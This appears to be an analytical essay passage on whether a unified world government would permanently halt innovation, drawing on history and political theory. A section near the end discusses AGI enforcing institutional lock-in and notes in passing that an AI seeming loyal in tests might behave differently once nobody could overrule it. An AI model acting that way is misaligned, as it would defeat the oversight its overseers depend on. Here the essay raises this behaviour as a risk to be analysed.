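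Farming is an awkward example for supporters of world government, though. If foragers twelve thousand years ago had lived under one, they would have had excellent reasons to ban agriculture, and their descendants might never have had cities or vaccines. Assadi acknowledges that most people alive today are richer, longer-lived and better educated than nearly everyone before them, and that choosing the future well would require a great deal of knowledge that people may never have. The pressure that forced unwilling foragers to farm also, in Mokyr's account, forced unwilling courts to accept new techniques. A government strong enough to remove that pressure could prevent terrible changes, but also changes that look terrible only to the first few generations.

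### Is a unified world inevitable or impossible?

Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable, and guessed that it would arrive within about two hundred years. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) took his argument as a sign that the idea was returning to mainstream scholarship. Weapons are part of his reasoning, since they have become so destructive that states can hardly protect themselves alone. But his main argument, as Jebari and Adler summarise it, is about recognition, which means accepting other people or groups as equals with an identity of their own. It goes roughly like this:

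1. People and groups want recognition so much that they sometimes sacrifice their security for it.
2. Unequal recognition is unstable. Those who lack it fight for it, and their superiors gain little from the respect of people they look down on.
3. States that recognise each other fight more limited wars and begin to cooperate against rogue states.
4. Any state can still withdraw its recognition, so people want an enforceable right to it.
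5. Only a world state can enforce that right, so every other arrangement eventually breaks down.

Wendt allows for setbacks. The weakest step seems to be the last, because people who would be dissatisfied without a world state may still not get one. Groups that want recognition have often demanded a state of their own, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to more than 190. Shannon and Wendt (2005) debated whether the theory leaves room for human choice in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, where Vaughn Shannon argued that a world state is not inevitable. In a talk a decade later, Wendt (2015) still thought it was inevitable.

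John Mearsheimer, a leading realist in international relations, thinks lasting world unity is unattainable. He argues that states have to seek power to survive because there is no authority above them. They use international institutions to serve their own interests, so no state that values its independence will submit to an institution that serves another state. A state can dominate its own region, but projecting military power across oceans is too difficult for it to conquer the world.

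Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by arguing that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, drones and cyberattacks reach much further than the British Empire's navy did. Assadi adds that a sudden change in economic growth could matter more than geography. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world GDP to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to around 95%. However, a much poorer opponent with nuclear weapons could still resist.

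Jebari and Adler mostly leave it to others to answer Mearsheimer's argument about institutions, although it is the greater threat to their case. They note that world trade rose from about 25% of global GDP in 1972 to 63% in 2022, and they expect trade and institutions to draw states together within centuries. But Mearsheimer could accept those figures and still deny that trading partners will give up control of their armies. Neither side in this debate has shown much more than that a world state looks possible.

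### Would a unified world keep experimenting?

Jebari and Adler's paper is about extinction and does not discuss stagnation. A system of world governance that kept everyone alive while all technological progress stopped would therefore count as a success by the paper's standard.

Bostrom takes the danger more seriously. He says that stopping technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe. He wants policing and global governance so that research can continue safely, with dangerous technologies slowed and protective ones sped up. The authority he has in mind would need to prevent great-power wars and control the most dangerous inventions, but wouldn't need to make states agree about anything else. But he concedes that a world government captured by a bad ideology or a special interest "might never allow experiments with alternatives". He is writing about political progress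 there, but a government that feared political experiments would probably fear some technologies too.

Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, thinks a global dictatorship might prefer stagnation, because officials can block all change more easily than they can work out which changes threaten the regime. The dictatorship would also have no foreign rivals to fall behind. Because of this risk, Assadi suggests that promoting cooperation between states may be wiser than promoting a world government.

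A better singleton could deliberately encourage experiment. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be like a large, rigid bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave people alone, or even increase the diversity of its society if that served its goals. But it is unclear why it would keep doing this. Its rulers might want longer lives, or protection from asteroids and new diseases, but no rival would overtake them if they postponed the research indefinitely. The most valuable experiments might also show that the rulers themselves were the problem. A secure government has much less reason to let a province try living without the government than to let it try a new crop.

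If Wendt is right that a world state stays stable only by recognising groups as distinct, it has a reason to protect their differences. That would preserve some cultural variety but might not protect inventors, since some groups would want recognition for the way of life that an invention threatened. The founders could also give provinces their own courts and money. But by Bostrom's definition, a singleton can defeat any internal threat to its supremacy, so those protections would last only while the centre respected them. Deudney wants to divide control of the weapons partly to avoid that dependence on the centre.

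Advanced AI might make a founding promise more durable. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, and that people might be able to reset them if their goals drifted. The founders of a world state could use such systems to enforce a rule that provinces must remain free to experiment. They would have to get the rule right the first time, because the systems would enforce a mistake just as reliably. The rule would also need an exception for black balls, and whoever decided which inventions qualified could use the exception to block other inventions.

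## The case for partial unity: federations, competing blocs and narrow treaties

Mokyr feared a world government, but he also didn't want the world to splinter into ever smaller states. In his 1993 essay for Reason, he imagines a "Global County" of a few large "villages", including a European, a North American and a Pacific one, and perhaps some others. Competition between the villages could make up for the competition lost within each. Mokyr thought this might be the best possible outcome.

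He set three conditions. The blocs must stay separate and keep competing. Nationalism must not weaken them from within, as it was then doing in the Balkans. And they must compete peacefully, since a trade war, let alone another Pearl Harbor, would be devastating.

His historical model is Europe from 1850 until 1914, when it stopped meeting the third condition. After 1870 the great powers became steadily less friendly, and German, British and French engineers tried to outdo each other in steel, chemicals and electrical engineering. Mokyr mentions Fritz Haber, an ardent nationalist who invented a way to fix nitrogen from the air. The process made fertiliser, but it also supplied Germany with explosives during the First World War, when Haber ran the German poison gas programme. Mokyr concedes that the war undid the era's achievements and that the Cold War came too close to disaster, but he doesn't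 say who would keep the peace between his blocs.

A few blocs would also protect against stagnation much less than many independent states would. With the invented rates from the ten-state example, three independent blocs would all be closed at once about 30% of the time ((2/3)³), compared with 1.7% for ten states and 67% for a world state. If a closed bloc can reopen only while another is open, three blocs that start open would all close for good after about 250 years on average, compared with 1,600 years for ten states. This counts somewhat against the second condition, because a bloc that broke up peacefully into independent states would lower the risk of stagnation. Mokyr was presumably worried that such breakups are rarely peaceful.

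### Kant's league of free states

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a league of states that would try to end all wars, not just one as a peace treaty does. The league would protect its members' freedom without ruling them, and no state could interfere by force with another's constitution. Kant also wanted everyone to have a right to visit other countries without being treated as an enemy. A country could turn a visitor away only if this would not destroy him, but he would have no right to settle. Gibbon's fugitive could therefore find at least temporary refuge in Kant's world, but an inventor who needed to stay and run a workshop for ten years would need the host country's permission.

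Kant explains his objection to a single world ruler in the essay's *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", stifle "the seeds of the good" and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a peace based on an equilibrium between states "in liveliest competition". Mokyr feared a similar stifling, but Kant's prediction of collapse suggests that it would not be permanent. Kant's premise is also weaker than it was in 1795, because a modern government can enforce its laws on the other side of the world.

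Kant was less opposed to a world republic than this suggests. He wrote that, according to reason, states should submit to common laws and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Since states refuse to do this, he settled for the league as a "negative surrogate" and admitted that war could break out again at any time. In *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), Pauline Kleingeld connects Kant's fear of despotism to a state of states established by coercion. On that reading, his objection has less force against a federation that states join freely.

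### Deudney's plan for mutual restraint

Kant's league has no way to stop a member that prepares for war, which matters much more when the member has nuclear weapons. Deudney recounts that most early thinkers who wanted to abolish the nuclear rivalry between states believed only a world state could do it (*Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, 2024). Some of them wanted this state to have a monopoly on nuclear weapons but no other powers. They proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rule out despotism.

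Deudney proposes that nobody, including international institutions, should have usable nuclear weapons. Governments would first inventory the world's fissile uranium and plutonium, which would roughly fill a high school basketball gym, and stop producing more plutonium. They would then dismantle every deployed weapon. Each member would keep the means to rebuild some weapons at heavily defended sites, which the other members would monitor. A leader who decided to use a nuclear weapon would first have to build one, and more than one authority would have to agree to its use. Leaders who broke the rules would personally face criminal charges. Deudney also suggests that leaders should occasionally gather to watch a real nuclear explosion from as close as is safe.

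Members could withdraw from this union. Because it would regulate only the most destructive weapons, the exit option would survive for nearly everything else.

Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, doubts that such a loose arrangement could work. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so an agency that could reliably find them and stop cheats would need many of the powers of a state. His main evidence is from 1946, when American officials planned to put atomic energy under international control. News that Soviet spies had penetrated the American project made the plan seem too risky. Bernard Baruch then presented a harsher version to the United Nations, in which the United States would hand over nothing until inspections were complete and the Soviet Union could not veto punishments. Stalin expected the United States to dominate the whole system and would not accept it. The American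 Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not enough.

Deudney's rebuildable arsenals are a partial answer, because if one country hid a few bombs, others would soon have bombs too, so a 99% guarantee might be enough. But in a crisis, each government would fear that its rival was about to finish rebuilding first, which could start the race the plan is meant to prevent. Craig also expects Russia and China to reject any system led by the United States, for much the same reasons Stalin had. No design for the arsenals can solve that problem, and Deudney himself thinks the prospects for new arms control are dim.

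### Exit inside a federation

The members of Kant's league and Deudney's union remain independent states. In a closer federation they would become provinces, and an inventor who met resistance would have to rely on moving from one province to another.

The economist Charles Tiebout gave the classic account of this kind of exit in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He asked how a government can discover which public services people want, given that everyone has a reason to understate his wants and let others pay. He answered that people reveal their wants by moving. A parent chooses the town with good schools, and a golfer may choose the one with a municipal course. With enough towns, the result resembles a market. Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on local jobs. He also assumed that no town's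 policies help or harm its neighbours.

People don't know what every town offers, but this may not matter much. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a minority of well-informed movers can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everyone. Engineers and investors in a new technology are probably part of that minority.

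Harm to neighbours is a bigger problem. Tiebout's examples are a town that fails to spray its elms against disease and one that polices its streets badly. He accepts that some form of integration may be necessary when such effects are large. A federation could reasonably let each province decide about driverless taxis, because an accident mostly hurts people nearby, but not about engineered viruses, which could spread to other provinces.

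Provincial governments also need a reason to welcome new industries. Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, argues that competition between provinces supports markets only when, besides having separate levels of government, a federation meets four conditions:

- Provinces have the main authority to regulate their own economies.
- Goods, capital and workers can move freely between provinces.
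- Provinces pay for their own mistakes and can't expect the centre to bail them out.
- The centre can't take away the provinces' powers whenever it likes.

Mexico lacked the last condition under Carlos Salinas, its president from 1988 to 1994. He removed more than half of the state governors, so a governor had little reason to try a policy that Salinas disliked.

Sharing tax revenue can also weaken a province's incentive to attract new industries. Suppose *n* provinces pool their revenue and divide it equally. A province that spends money to attract an industry pays the whole cost but receives only 1/*n* of the extra revenue. With Argentina's 23 provinces, this would be about four centavos of each new peso. Chinese provinces, by contrast, kept an average of 89% of their additional revenue between 1981 and 1992, a period of rapid growth. This is only a correlation, and China was changing in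 many other ways at the time. Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism* quotes Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman, who argue that under a range of plausible conditions, federal systems won't behave as Weingast predicts.

Somebody with a blocked invention needs free movement, a province with real authority over the technology, and a centre that can't override that province.

### Stem cells in America and gene editing in Europe

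Research on human embryonic stem cells survived political opposition in the United States partly because states could set different policies, so scientists barred from the work in one state could do it in another. The research was controversial because obtaining the cells destroys embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines. South Dakota had gone further and made research that destroys embryos a crime. But in 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion of state borrowing to pay for stem cell research.

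California had the authority to allow the research and enough money to replace the missing federal grants, but the federal government could still override it. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban human cloning nationwide, including the cloning of embryos for research, and the bills failed only because the Senate did not pass them. Researchers could also leave the United States altogether. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell researcher, left San Francisco for Cambridge in England in 2001, three years before California's vote.

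In the European Union, by contrast, a court ruling prevented member states from offering looser rules for gene-edited plants. In 2015 the Swedish authorities had concluded that some plants edited with CRISPR, a tool for making precise changes to DNA, fell outside the EU's law on genetically modified organisms. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law did cover plants made with such techniques. Plant breeders could still move freely between member states, but they could not escape the law by doing so.

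EU countries can still differ by being stricter. Since 2015 a government has been able to ban its farmers from growing a genetically modified crop that the EU has approved, but it can't let them grow one that the EU hasn't approved. The variety that remains doesn't help an inventor, who needs somewhere more permissive.

European plant breeders could still move to countries outside the EU. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, and in 2023 Parliament passed a law that eased the rules on gene-edited plants in England. The European Commission proposed looser rules for the EU that same year. Under a world federation with rules like the EU's, breeders would have no outside country to move to, and member countries could leave only if they had a right of withdrawal like the one in Deudney's plan.

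### Would partial unity stay partial?

Deudney's plan gives some reason to worry that a treaty on one technology would spread to others. He points out that nuclear arms control has mostly dealt with missiles and aircraft rather than the bombs themselves, and he wants more attention given to abolishing ballistic missiles, which have a lot in common with the rockets that launch satellites. He also wants weapons laboratories to be more open, and restraints on new weapons to begin much earlier in the process that leads from basic science to deployment. His other proposals include uniform standards of policing, parallel changes to national constitutions and school lessons about nuclear war. There is a reason for each of these measures, but together they affect much more than fissile material.

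Open laboratories could help innovation, because scientists would learn more about each other's work. Restraints on basic research are a bigger danger to it, because nobody knows in advance what else the research will lead to. A nuclear treaty can rely less on such restraints because fissile material is scarce and gives off detectable radiation, so inspectors can watch the material instead of the scientists. Under a treaty on engineered viruses, inspectors would probably have to watch many more laboratories.

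But past arms treaties have mostly stayed narrow. States have banned nuclear weapons from Antarctica, the seabed and orbit without then adopting common rules for crops or medicines. Deudney instead complains that the United States has abandoned several landmark treaties and that the system is unravelling.

The European Coal and Steel Community is the best counterexample to the claim that narrow treaties stay narrow. As Jebari and Adler explain, its purpose was partly to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible" by pooling two industries that both countries needed for weapons. It later grew into the EU, whose court has ruled even on gene-edited plants. But its founders openly described it as a first step towards a European federation, so its growth is weak evidence that a treaty would expand against its members' wishes.

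The EU also shows that a central authority can harmonise laws without an army. Its members kept their own armed forces, and much of the pressure for common rules came from trade. Jebari and Adler note that early trade institutions concentrated on cutting tariffs and standardising products, while modern ones focus more on harmonising regulations. In principle, then, a world authority could control weapons without having any power over plant breeding.

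Keeping a common market from harmonising rules would be much harder. Internal exit requires free movement between provinces, but freer movement makes it harder for each province to keep its own rules. A province that has to accept its neighbour's gene-edited wheat, for example, will want a say in how the neighbour regulates it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek was more optimistic. He called for nations to give up their sovereignty and form a federation in a 1939 essay, which Brandon Christensen recalls in Cosmos + Taxis' *Sovereignties, Social Orders, and Internationalism* (2022). Hayek expected a large and varied federation to agree on few economic controls, because a Swedish worker would not want to pay more for oranges to help growers in California. But EU members have agreed on a great many common rules, which counts against his prediction.

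A world federation that held all the weapons could also break a promise to leave decisions about crops and medicines to its provinces. Weingast cites James Madison's argument that the American states would be alarmed by any abuse by the centre and resist it together, but admits that too little is known about what makes some federations succeed. Resistance would be easier under Deudney's plan, in which states keep their conventional armies and the right to leave, but the states could also use those armies against each other.

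## Could a closed world reopen with no outside power?

Mokyr's warning that progress would end depends on the unstated assumption that a closed society needs outside help to reopen. The nearest thing to a test of this assumption is the history of large states that kept foreigners at a distance or dominated most of the people they could reach.

### Japan before Perry's warships

In the popular account, Japan stagnated for two centuries until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships in 1853.

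Japan was unusually open before its military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, closed it. In 1599, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450-1770*, traders were carrying goods and people between Japan and all of coastal Asia, and Southeast Asia had Japanese settlements. In the 1630s the shoguns forbade their subjects to go abroad and expelled the Portuguese. This removed the exit option for people, but foreign goods and news still came in. *Japan in East Asian History* explains that the shogunate left its foreign relations to three outlying domains and the trading city of Nagasaki, the country's "four portals". The Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade, and they did so from Dejima, a small island at Nagasaki.

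The economy also grew. Broadberry, Bassino and colleagues estimate in *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* that income per head rose by 0.08% a year over those eleven centuries, mostly between 1450 and 1600 and after 1721. The second period of growth began while the country was closed. But growth of 0.08% a year raises income by only 17% in two centuries, whereas income in Britain and Sweden has risen roughly twentyfold over the past two.

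In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed Japan's ban on foreign books, partly because he wanted a more accurate calendar. Japanese doctors and astronomers went on to learn Dutch and translate European textbooks. No foreign fleet was threatening Japan at the time, so this is a good example of a closed government opening a little by its own choice. However, Yoshimune could let in European science, and a world state would have no foreign science to draw on.

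By the time Perry came, some Japanese had been copying Western weapons for about two decades. Takashima Shūhan learned to make firearms by studying guns he got from the Dutch, and founded a school of gunnery in 1834. The authorities jailed him in 1842 for advocating Western technology and released him only after Perry's arrival, according to *Takashima-Style Cannon*, a guide from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT). The domain of Saga, which guarded Nagasaki harbour, had more freedom to experiment. In 1850 it built Japan's first reverberatory furnace, which melts iron without letting it touch the fuel, and later cast cannon. The Institute of Developing Economies' *Iron and Steel* notes that Japan's early furnace builders had only a Dutch book to guide them.

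After Perry appeared, the shogunate decided it needed cannon too and ordered them from Saga, which planned to make fifty, according to the Saga Museum's *Arrival of the Black Ships and the Modernization of Saga Domain*. In 1855 the domain of Chōshū sent four men to learn how the furnace worked. Saga refused to tell them, MLIT reports, but one of them brought home rough sketches.

So Perry did not create the demand for change. But Saga's leaders were also reacting to foreigners. The Saga Museum's *Guarding Nagasaki Harbor and the Sign of Saga Domain's Modernization* traces their alarm to 1808, when a British frigate entered Nagasaki disguised as a Dutch ship, and to China's defeat by Britain in 1842. Without the frigate, the war and the Dutch book, Saga probably would not have built the furnace. Japan also had more than 250 domains, many with their own soldiers and finances, so it was less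 unified than a world state might be.

### China and Rome

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644, allowed more foreign contact than the shoguns did but controlled it closely. From 1757 it confined European sea trade to Canton, where foreigners had to deal with licensed merchants. Farming continued to expand, helped by maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas, and the population roughly doubled in the eighteenth century. But Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues found that income per head trended downward in China while it rose in Japan. They also found a downward trend in India, which had no comparable policy of closure, so closure alone probably doesn't explain China's decline.

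Britain went to war with China in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium, and the treaty of 1842 opened five ports. Some Chinese writers had wanted reform long before that. Gong Zizhen criticised how the state chose and treated its officials, and he based his arguments on the Chinese classics instead of foreign examples. Soon after the defeat, Wei Yuan published a book on the maritime countries that recommended learning the foreigners' best techniques in order to resist them. The court did little about it until the 1860s, after Britain and France had won a second war and occupied Beijing. As late as 1877, officials bought a new British-built railway near Shanghai and tore it up.

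Foreign pressure doesn't reliably reopen a country. News of China's first defeat helped persuade Saga to build its furnace within eight years, while the Qing court built modern arsenals only after a second defeat. Gong is the Chinese reformer most relevant to a world state, because his complaints did not depend on foreigners. But he mainly wanted better government, and the court did not adopt his programme.

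Late Rome's merchants traded as far as India and it had a powerful neighbour in Persia, but it was closed in a different sense, because its emperors tried to stop their subjects from changing occupation. Fourth-century laws bound many tenant farmers to the land and obliged bakers' sons to become bakers. Some techniques still spread, including the watermill and the bound book, which replaced the scroll. An anonymous Roman of that period sent the emperors a plan for lower public spending and better war machines, including a warship with paddle wheels driven by oxen, but there is no evidence that anyone built the ship.

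Bennett (2022) notes in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* that historians have proposed more than 200 causes for Rome's fall. Outsiders certainly mattered. When the Vandals took Carthage in 439, for example, the western government lost one of its richest sources of tax. But Roman generals had also spent generations fighting one another for the throne, and few of them wanted to reform the empire.

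Scheidel argues that the Roman Empire's disappearance eventually helped western Europe, but that the benefits took many centuries to arrive. The recovery also relied on places that had not collapsed. Much of Aristotle's work returned to western Europe from Constantinople or through Arabic translations. If a world state fell apart everywhere at once, its successors would have only what had survived in their own libraries.

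### Caplan on why tyrannies fail

Bryan Caplan argues in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that the existence of freer countries is probably the main reason totalitarian regimes moderate. He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human behaviour, usually through an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media and the economy. The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky.

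He thinks it was mostly lucky. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only to foreign armies. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Such regimes handle succession badly. When the leader dies, the next one may not be willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

Foreign countries make a totalitarian regime much more likely to open up. Party officials, including future leaders, see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and some lose faith in their own system. The regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls behind. After a few generations, its neighbours may be able to overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

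A totalitarian world government would not face this choice. Its officials would see no better society elsewhere, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, might do nearly as well, since each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. The danger for them would be secession, because each new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

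Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also estimates how this would change under various conditions:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
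| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork, and they may also be inconsistent. If a single country would bring a 25% chance of this outcome, and the overall chance is 5%, then the chance that the world ever becomes a single country can't be more than 20% (0.05 ÷ 0.25). Yet Caplan also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. Perhaps he means a looser union whose members still count as independent countries. Otherwise, either his overall estimate is too low or his 25% is too high.

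A closed world also wouldn't have to be totalitarian. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time alongside freer ones, because many keep their people reasonably prosperous. Mokyr worried about a still milder case, a benevolent world government that gives in to vested interests. Its citizens could presumably complain, publish and vote, so they would have ways to reopen it that Stalin's subjects lacked.

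### Did the Soviet Union and China need foreign examples?

Mikhail Gorbachev fits Caplan's argument well. He had travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he became the Soviet leader in 1985, and he knew how far his country had fallen behind. His moderate reforms got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan thinks the other leaders could have prevented this by considering only hardliners to lead the country.

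The changes after Stalin's death fit less well. Within weeks, in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. Nikita Khrushchev later released most of the remaining slave labourers and denounced Stalin's crimes. Comparison with the West may have played some part in this, but Stalin's colleagues had a more immediate reason to end the terror, since it could kill them too. Officials under a totalitarian world government would have the same reason. Ending the terror did not make the Soviet Union free, though, and the leaders who removed Khrushchev in 1964 suppressed public discussion of the party's past.

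China's reforms after Mao's death in 1976 had both domestic and foreign sources. In 1978 farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land among their households. They didn't need a foreign model, because older villagers had farmed family plots before collectivisation in the 1950s, and their province had briefly returned to a similar system after the famine. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's leader, allowed household farming to spread. This is fairly good evidence that a closed society can reopen by returning to a practice it remembers.

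Chinese industry depended much more on the outside world. Deng visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, and two years later his government opened a special economic zone in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, to attract foreign investment and technology. A closed world state could have copied Xiaogang's example, but it would have had no outside economy like Hong Kong's to provide investment and technology.

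North Korea shows that succession does not always open a closed regime. Since Caplan's chapter appeared, it has passed power to a third generation of the same family, despite having a rich and free neighbour that speaks the same language.

To last a thousand years, a regime would have to survive about fifty successions if each leader ruled for twenty years. Suppose each succession has a 5% chance of producing a reformer. The chance of getting through all fifty without one is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). If careful screening cuts the risk to 1%, that chance rises to about 61%. A single reformer might fail, as Khrushchev partly did, so these figures overstate the chance of reopening. But permanent closure requires the chance of a reformer at each succession to become extremely small and stay that way.

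### Do old states break down by themselves?

A world state could also reopen if its elite split or its provinces broke away. Bennett built a computer model of the large farming states and nomadic confederations of Afro-Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500, in which internal conflict is a major cause of new states. Each farming state has a class of warriors who live on the farmers' surplus. While the state is conquering new land, there is enough for all of them. Once it can't expand, their numbers keep growing and they compete for what is left. When the warriors in some region reach 85% of the number it can support, the state splits into two factions and a civil war begins.

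A world state could never expand, at least on Earth, so it would seem to risk civil war from the start. In Bennett's model, populations grow by up to 1.35% a year, and growth slows as they approach the limit. Ignoring migration and deaths in war, a warrior class that began at half the limit would reach the 85% threshold after about 130 years. But Bennett assumed in the model that crowding leads to civil war, so the model is not evidence that it does so in other societies. Modern elites have small families, and a growing economy can create new positions for them. A stagnant world state would lack that growth, so its stagnation would have some tendency to undermine itself.

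Hanson supports his fear that rules decay by citing *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), a statistical study of how long states last. The study uses survival analysis, a method normally applied to deaths in a population or failures in machines. The method estimates how likely something is to end in a given year if it has lasted until then. If states did not age, a state in its first year would be as likely to end as one in its hundredth.

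*States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) describes how Scheffer and colleagues compiled a list of 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and compared it with Seshat, a separate database of 291 political units. In both datasets, the risk of ending rose over the first two centuries and then stayed roughly constant at a high level. An earlier study of 42 empires had found no effect of age. Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the rising risk, including environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense, but the survival analysis does not show which of these is responsible.

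The levelling off doesn't make permanence more likely. A state with a hypothetical constant 0.5% risk of ending each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting another thousand years. To have an even chance, it would need to keep the annual risk below about 0.07%.

It isn't clear that the finding would apply to a world state, though, because almost all of these states had neighbours, and foreign conquest ended many of them. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other outside shocks are often triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. If he is right, taking away foreign armies would remove one trigger but leave the underlying weakness. Even so, a weak state might survive for a long time if nobody attacked it.

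A state can also end without its society reopening. The endings in the study include some changes of ruling elite as well as complete collapses. Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years, according to Washington State University, but China did not split into lasting independent states when the Qing replaced the Ming. The data are some evidence that the rulers of a world state would eventually lose power, but little evidence of what the next rulers would do.

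Secession would probably help more than a change of dynasty, because an independent province would give everyone else a place outside the world state again. But secession might fail or start a nuclear war. A complete collapse would end the world state's control over technology, but it could also destroy much of the knowledge and industry needed to develop any. Some old states avoided both breakup and collapse. In a University of Exeter statement, the researchers said that some societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so.

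### Surveillance, longer lives and AI

These routes to renewal depend on rulers dying, officials keeping their doubts to themselves, and soldiers sometimes refusing to shoot, all of which technology might change.

Caplan doubts that more cameras would make totalitarianism last much longer. After Stalin, he says, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. He thinks the serious threat to the regime comes from secret sceptics inside the party, whose thoughts cameras can't detect. He worries more about brain scans that could reveal their doubts, and about genetic screening that could keep independent-minded people out of power. Cameras might matter more for secession, since it is hard to organise a breakaway province without holding meetings that cameras could record.

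Longer lives could make succession rare. Caplan suggests that if medicine had kept Stalin and Mao in peak condition, they would probably still be in power. Longer life would not protect a ruler from assassination or a coup by impatient deputies. Long-lived citizens might also remember a freer time, which could help reopen their society. Caplan thinks it would be madness to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk of tyranny.

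Advanced AI might remove more of these routes at once. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or outperform people at nearly all economically important work. They argue that computers can store a detailed description of an institution's goals without errors for a very long time, by keeping many copies and correcting any that become damaged, and that with enough investment, people could build AI systems that faithfully pursue those goals. In their view, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

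Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how an AGI might enforce a constitution. The founders would give the AGI the power to do so and keep copies of it in several places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all. The systems doing everyday enforcement would continue to learn, and their goals might drift. To check them, the institution could reload the original AGI and ask whether they were still doing what the founders wanted. Forethought compares this to the United States asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the Constitution means and treating their answers as final.

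If it worked, the institution would never have a succession crisis. AI police and soldiers would not join a rebellion or refuse orders out of sympathy, and AI officials would have no private ambitions to fight over. Even if every human came to oppose the founders' rules, they might have no way to change them. This lock-in would be much stronger than in any of the historical cases, where every government depended on people who could change their minds.

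The second step is the most doubtful. The founders would have to give the AI the goals they intended and be able to tell whether they had succeeded. An AI that seemed loyal in tests might behave differently once nobody could overrule it. Even a perfectly loyal AI would meet situations the founders never imagined. If it interpreted their rules flexibly, the institution would change over time, and if it didn't, the rules might fail to deal with a new disease or natural disaster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a good case that such lock-in may be possible, but that doesn't make it likely. The founders would also have to want to block innovation in the first place.

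A world that turned against new technology before developing AGI could not use AGI to stay closed. The most dangerous case is therefore a world that keeps innovating until it can stop innovation permanently.

### Could space settlements become a new outside?

Independent settlements in space would give a closed Earth an outside source of knowledge, as the Dutch gave Tokugawa Japan, and perhaps an outside power able to force it open, as Perry did. Distance would help protect them. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, which makes close supervision awkward, though the delay would not stop Earth from cutting off supplies. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. A government on Earth that ordered a colony there to stop some line of research would wait over eight years for a reply, and enforcing the order would take much longer.

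But settlers would first have to reach other planets, and a world state that had stopped technological progress might never develop the ships. One that already had ships could decide who was allowed to leave, and could send AI systems to enforce its rules in each new settlement. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* includes space settlement among the developments that could have extremely long-lasting effects, and those effects could be good or bad for innovation. If independent societies settle other planets before Earth unifies, there will be societies outside the world state that are very hard to cut off. If a world state controls the settlement, the new societies may be as closed as Earth.

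### What evidence would help?

No large state has ever existed without neighbours, so history can't settle the question directly, but it could provide better evidence than it has so far. Researchers could separate the states that Scheffer and colleagues studied into those that fell to foreign conquest and those that broke down internally. They could then check whether states with few or weak neighbours lasted longer, and whether new techniques spread faster after those states ended. If isolated states broke down about as often as others, and their successors were usually more open, Mokyr's assumption would look much weaker.

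It would also help to find governments that lifted a ban on a useful technique when they had no foreign threat to worry about and no foreign example to copy. One clear case would show that outside help isn't always necessary. Estimating how often closed societies reopen unaided would take many such cases, along with cases in which bans stayed in place. The case of the Xiaogang farmers comes close, but they were returning to an old practice. Cases in which people asked to try something they had never seen would be more useful for judging a world state that had blocked an entirely new technology.

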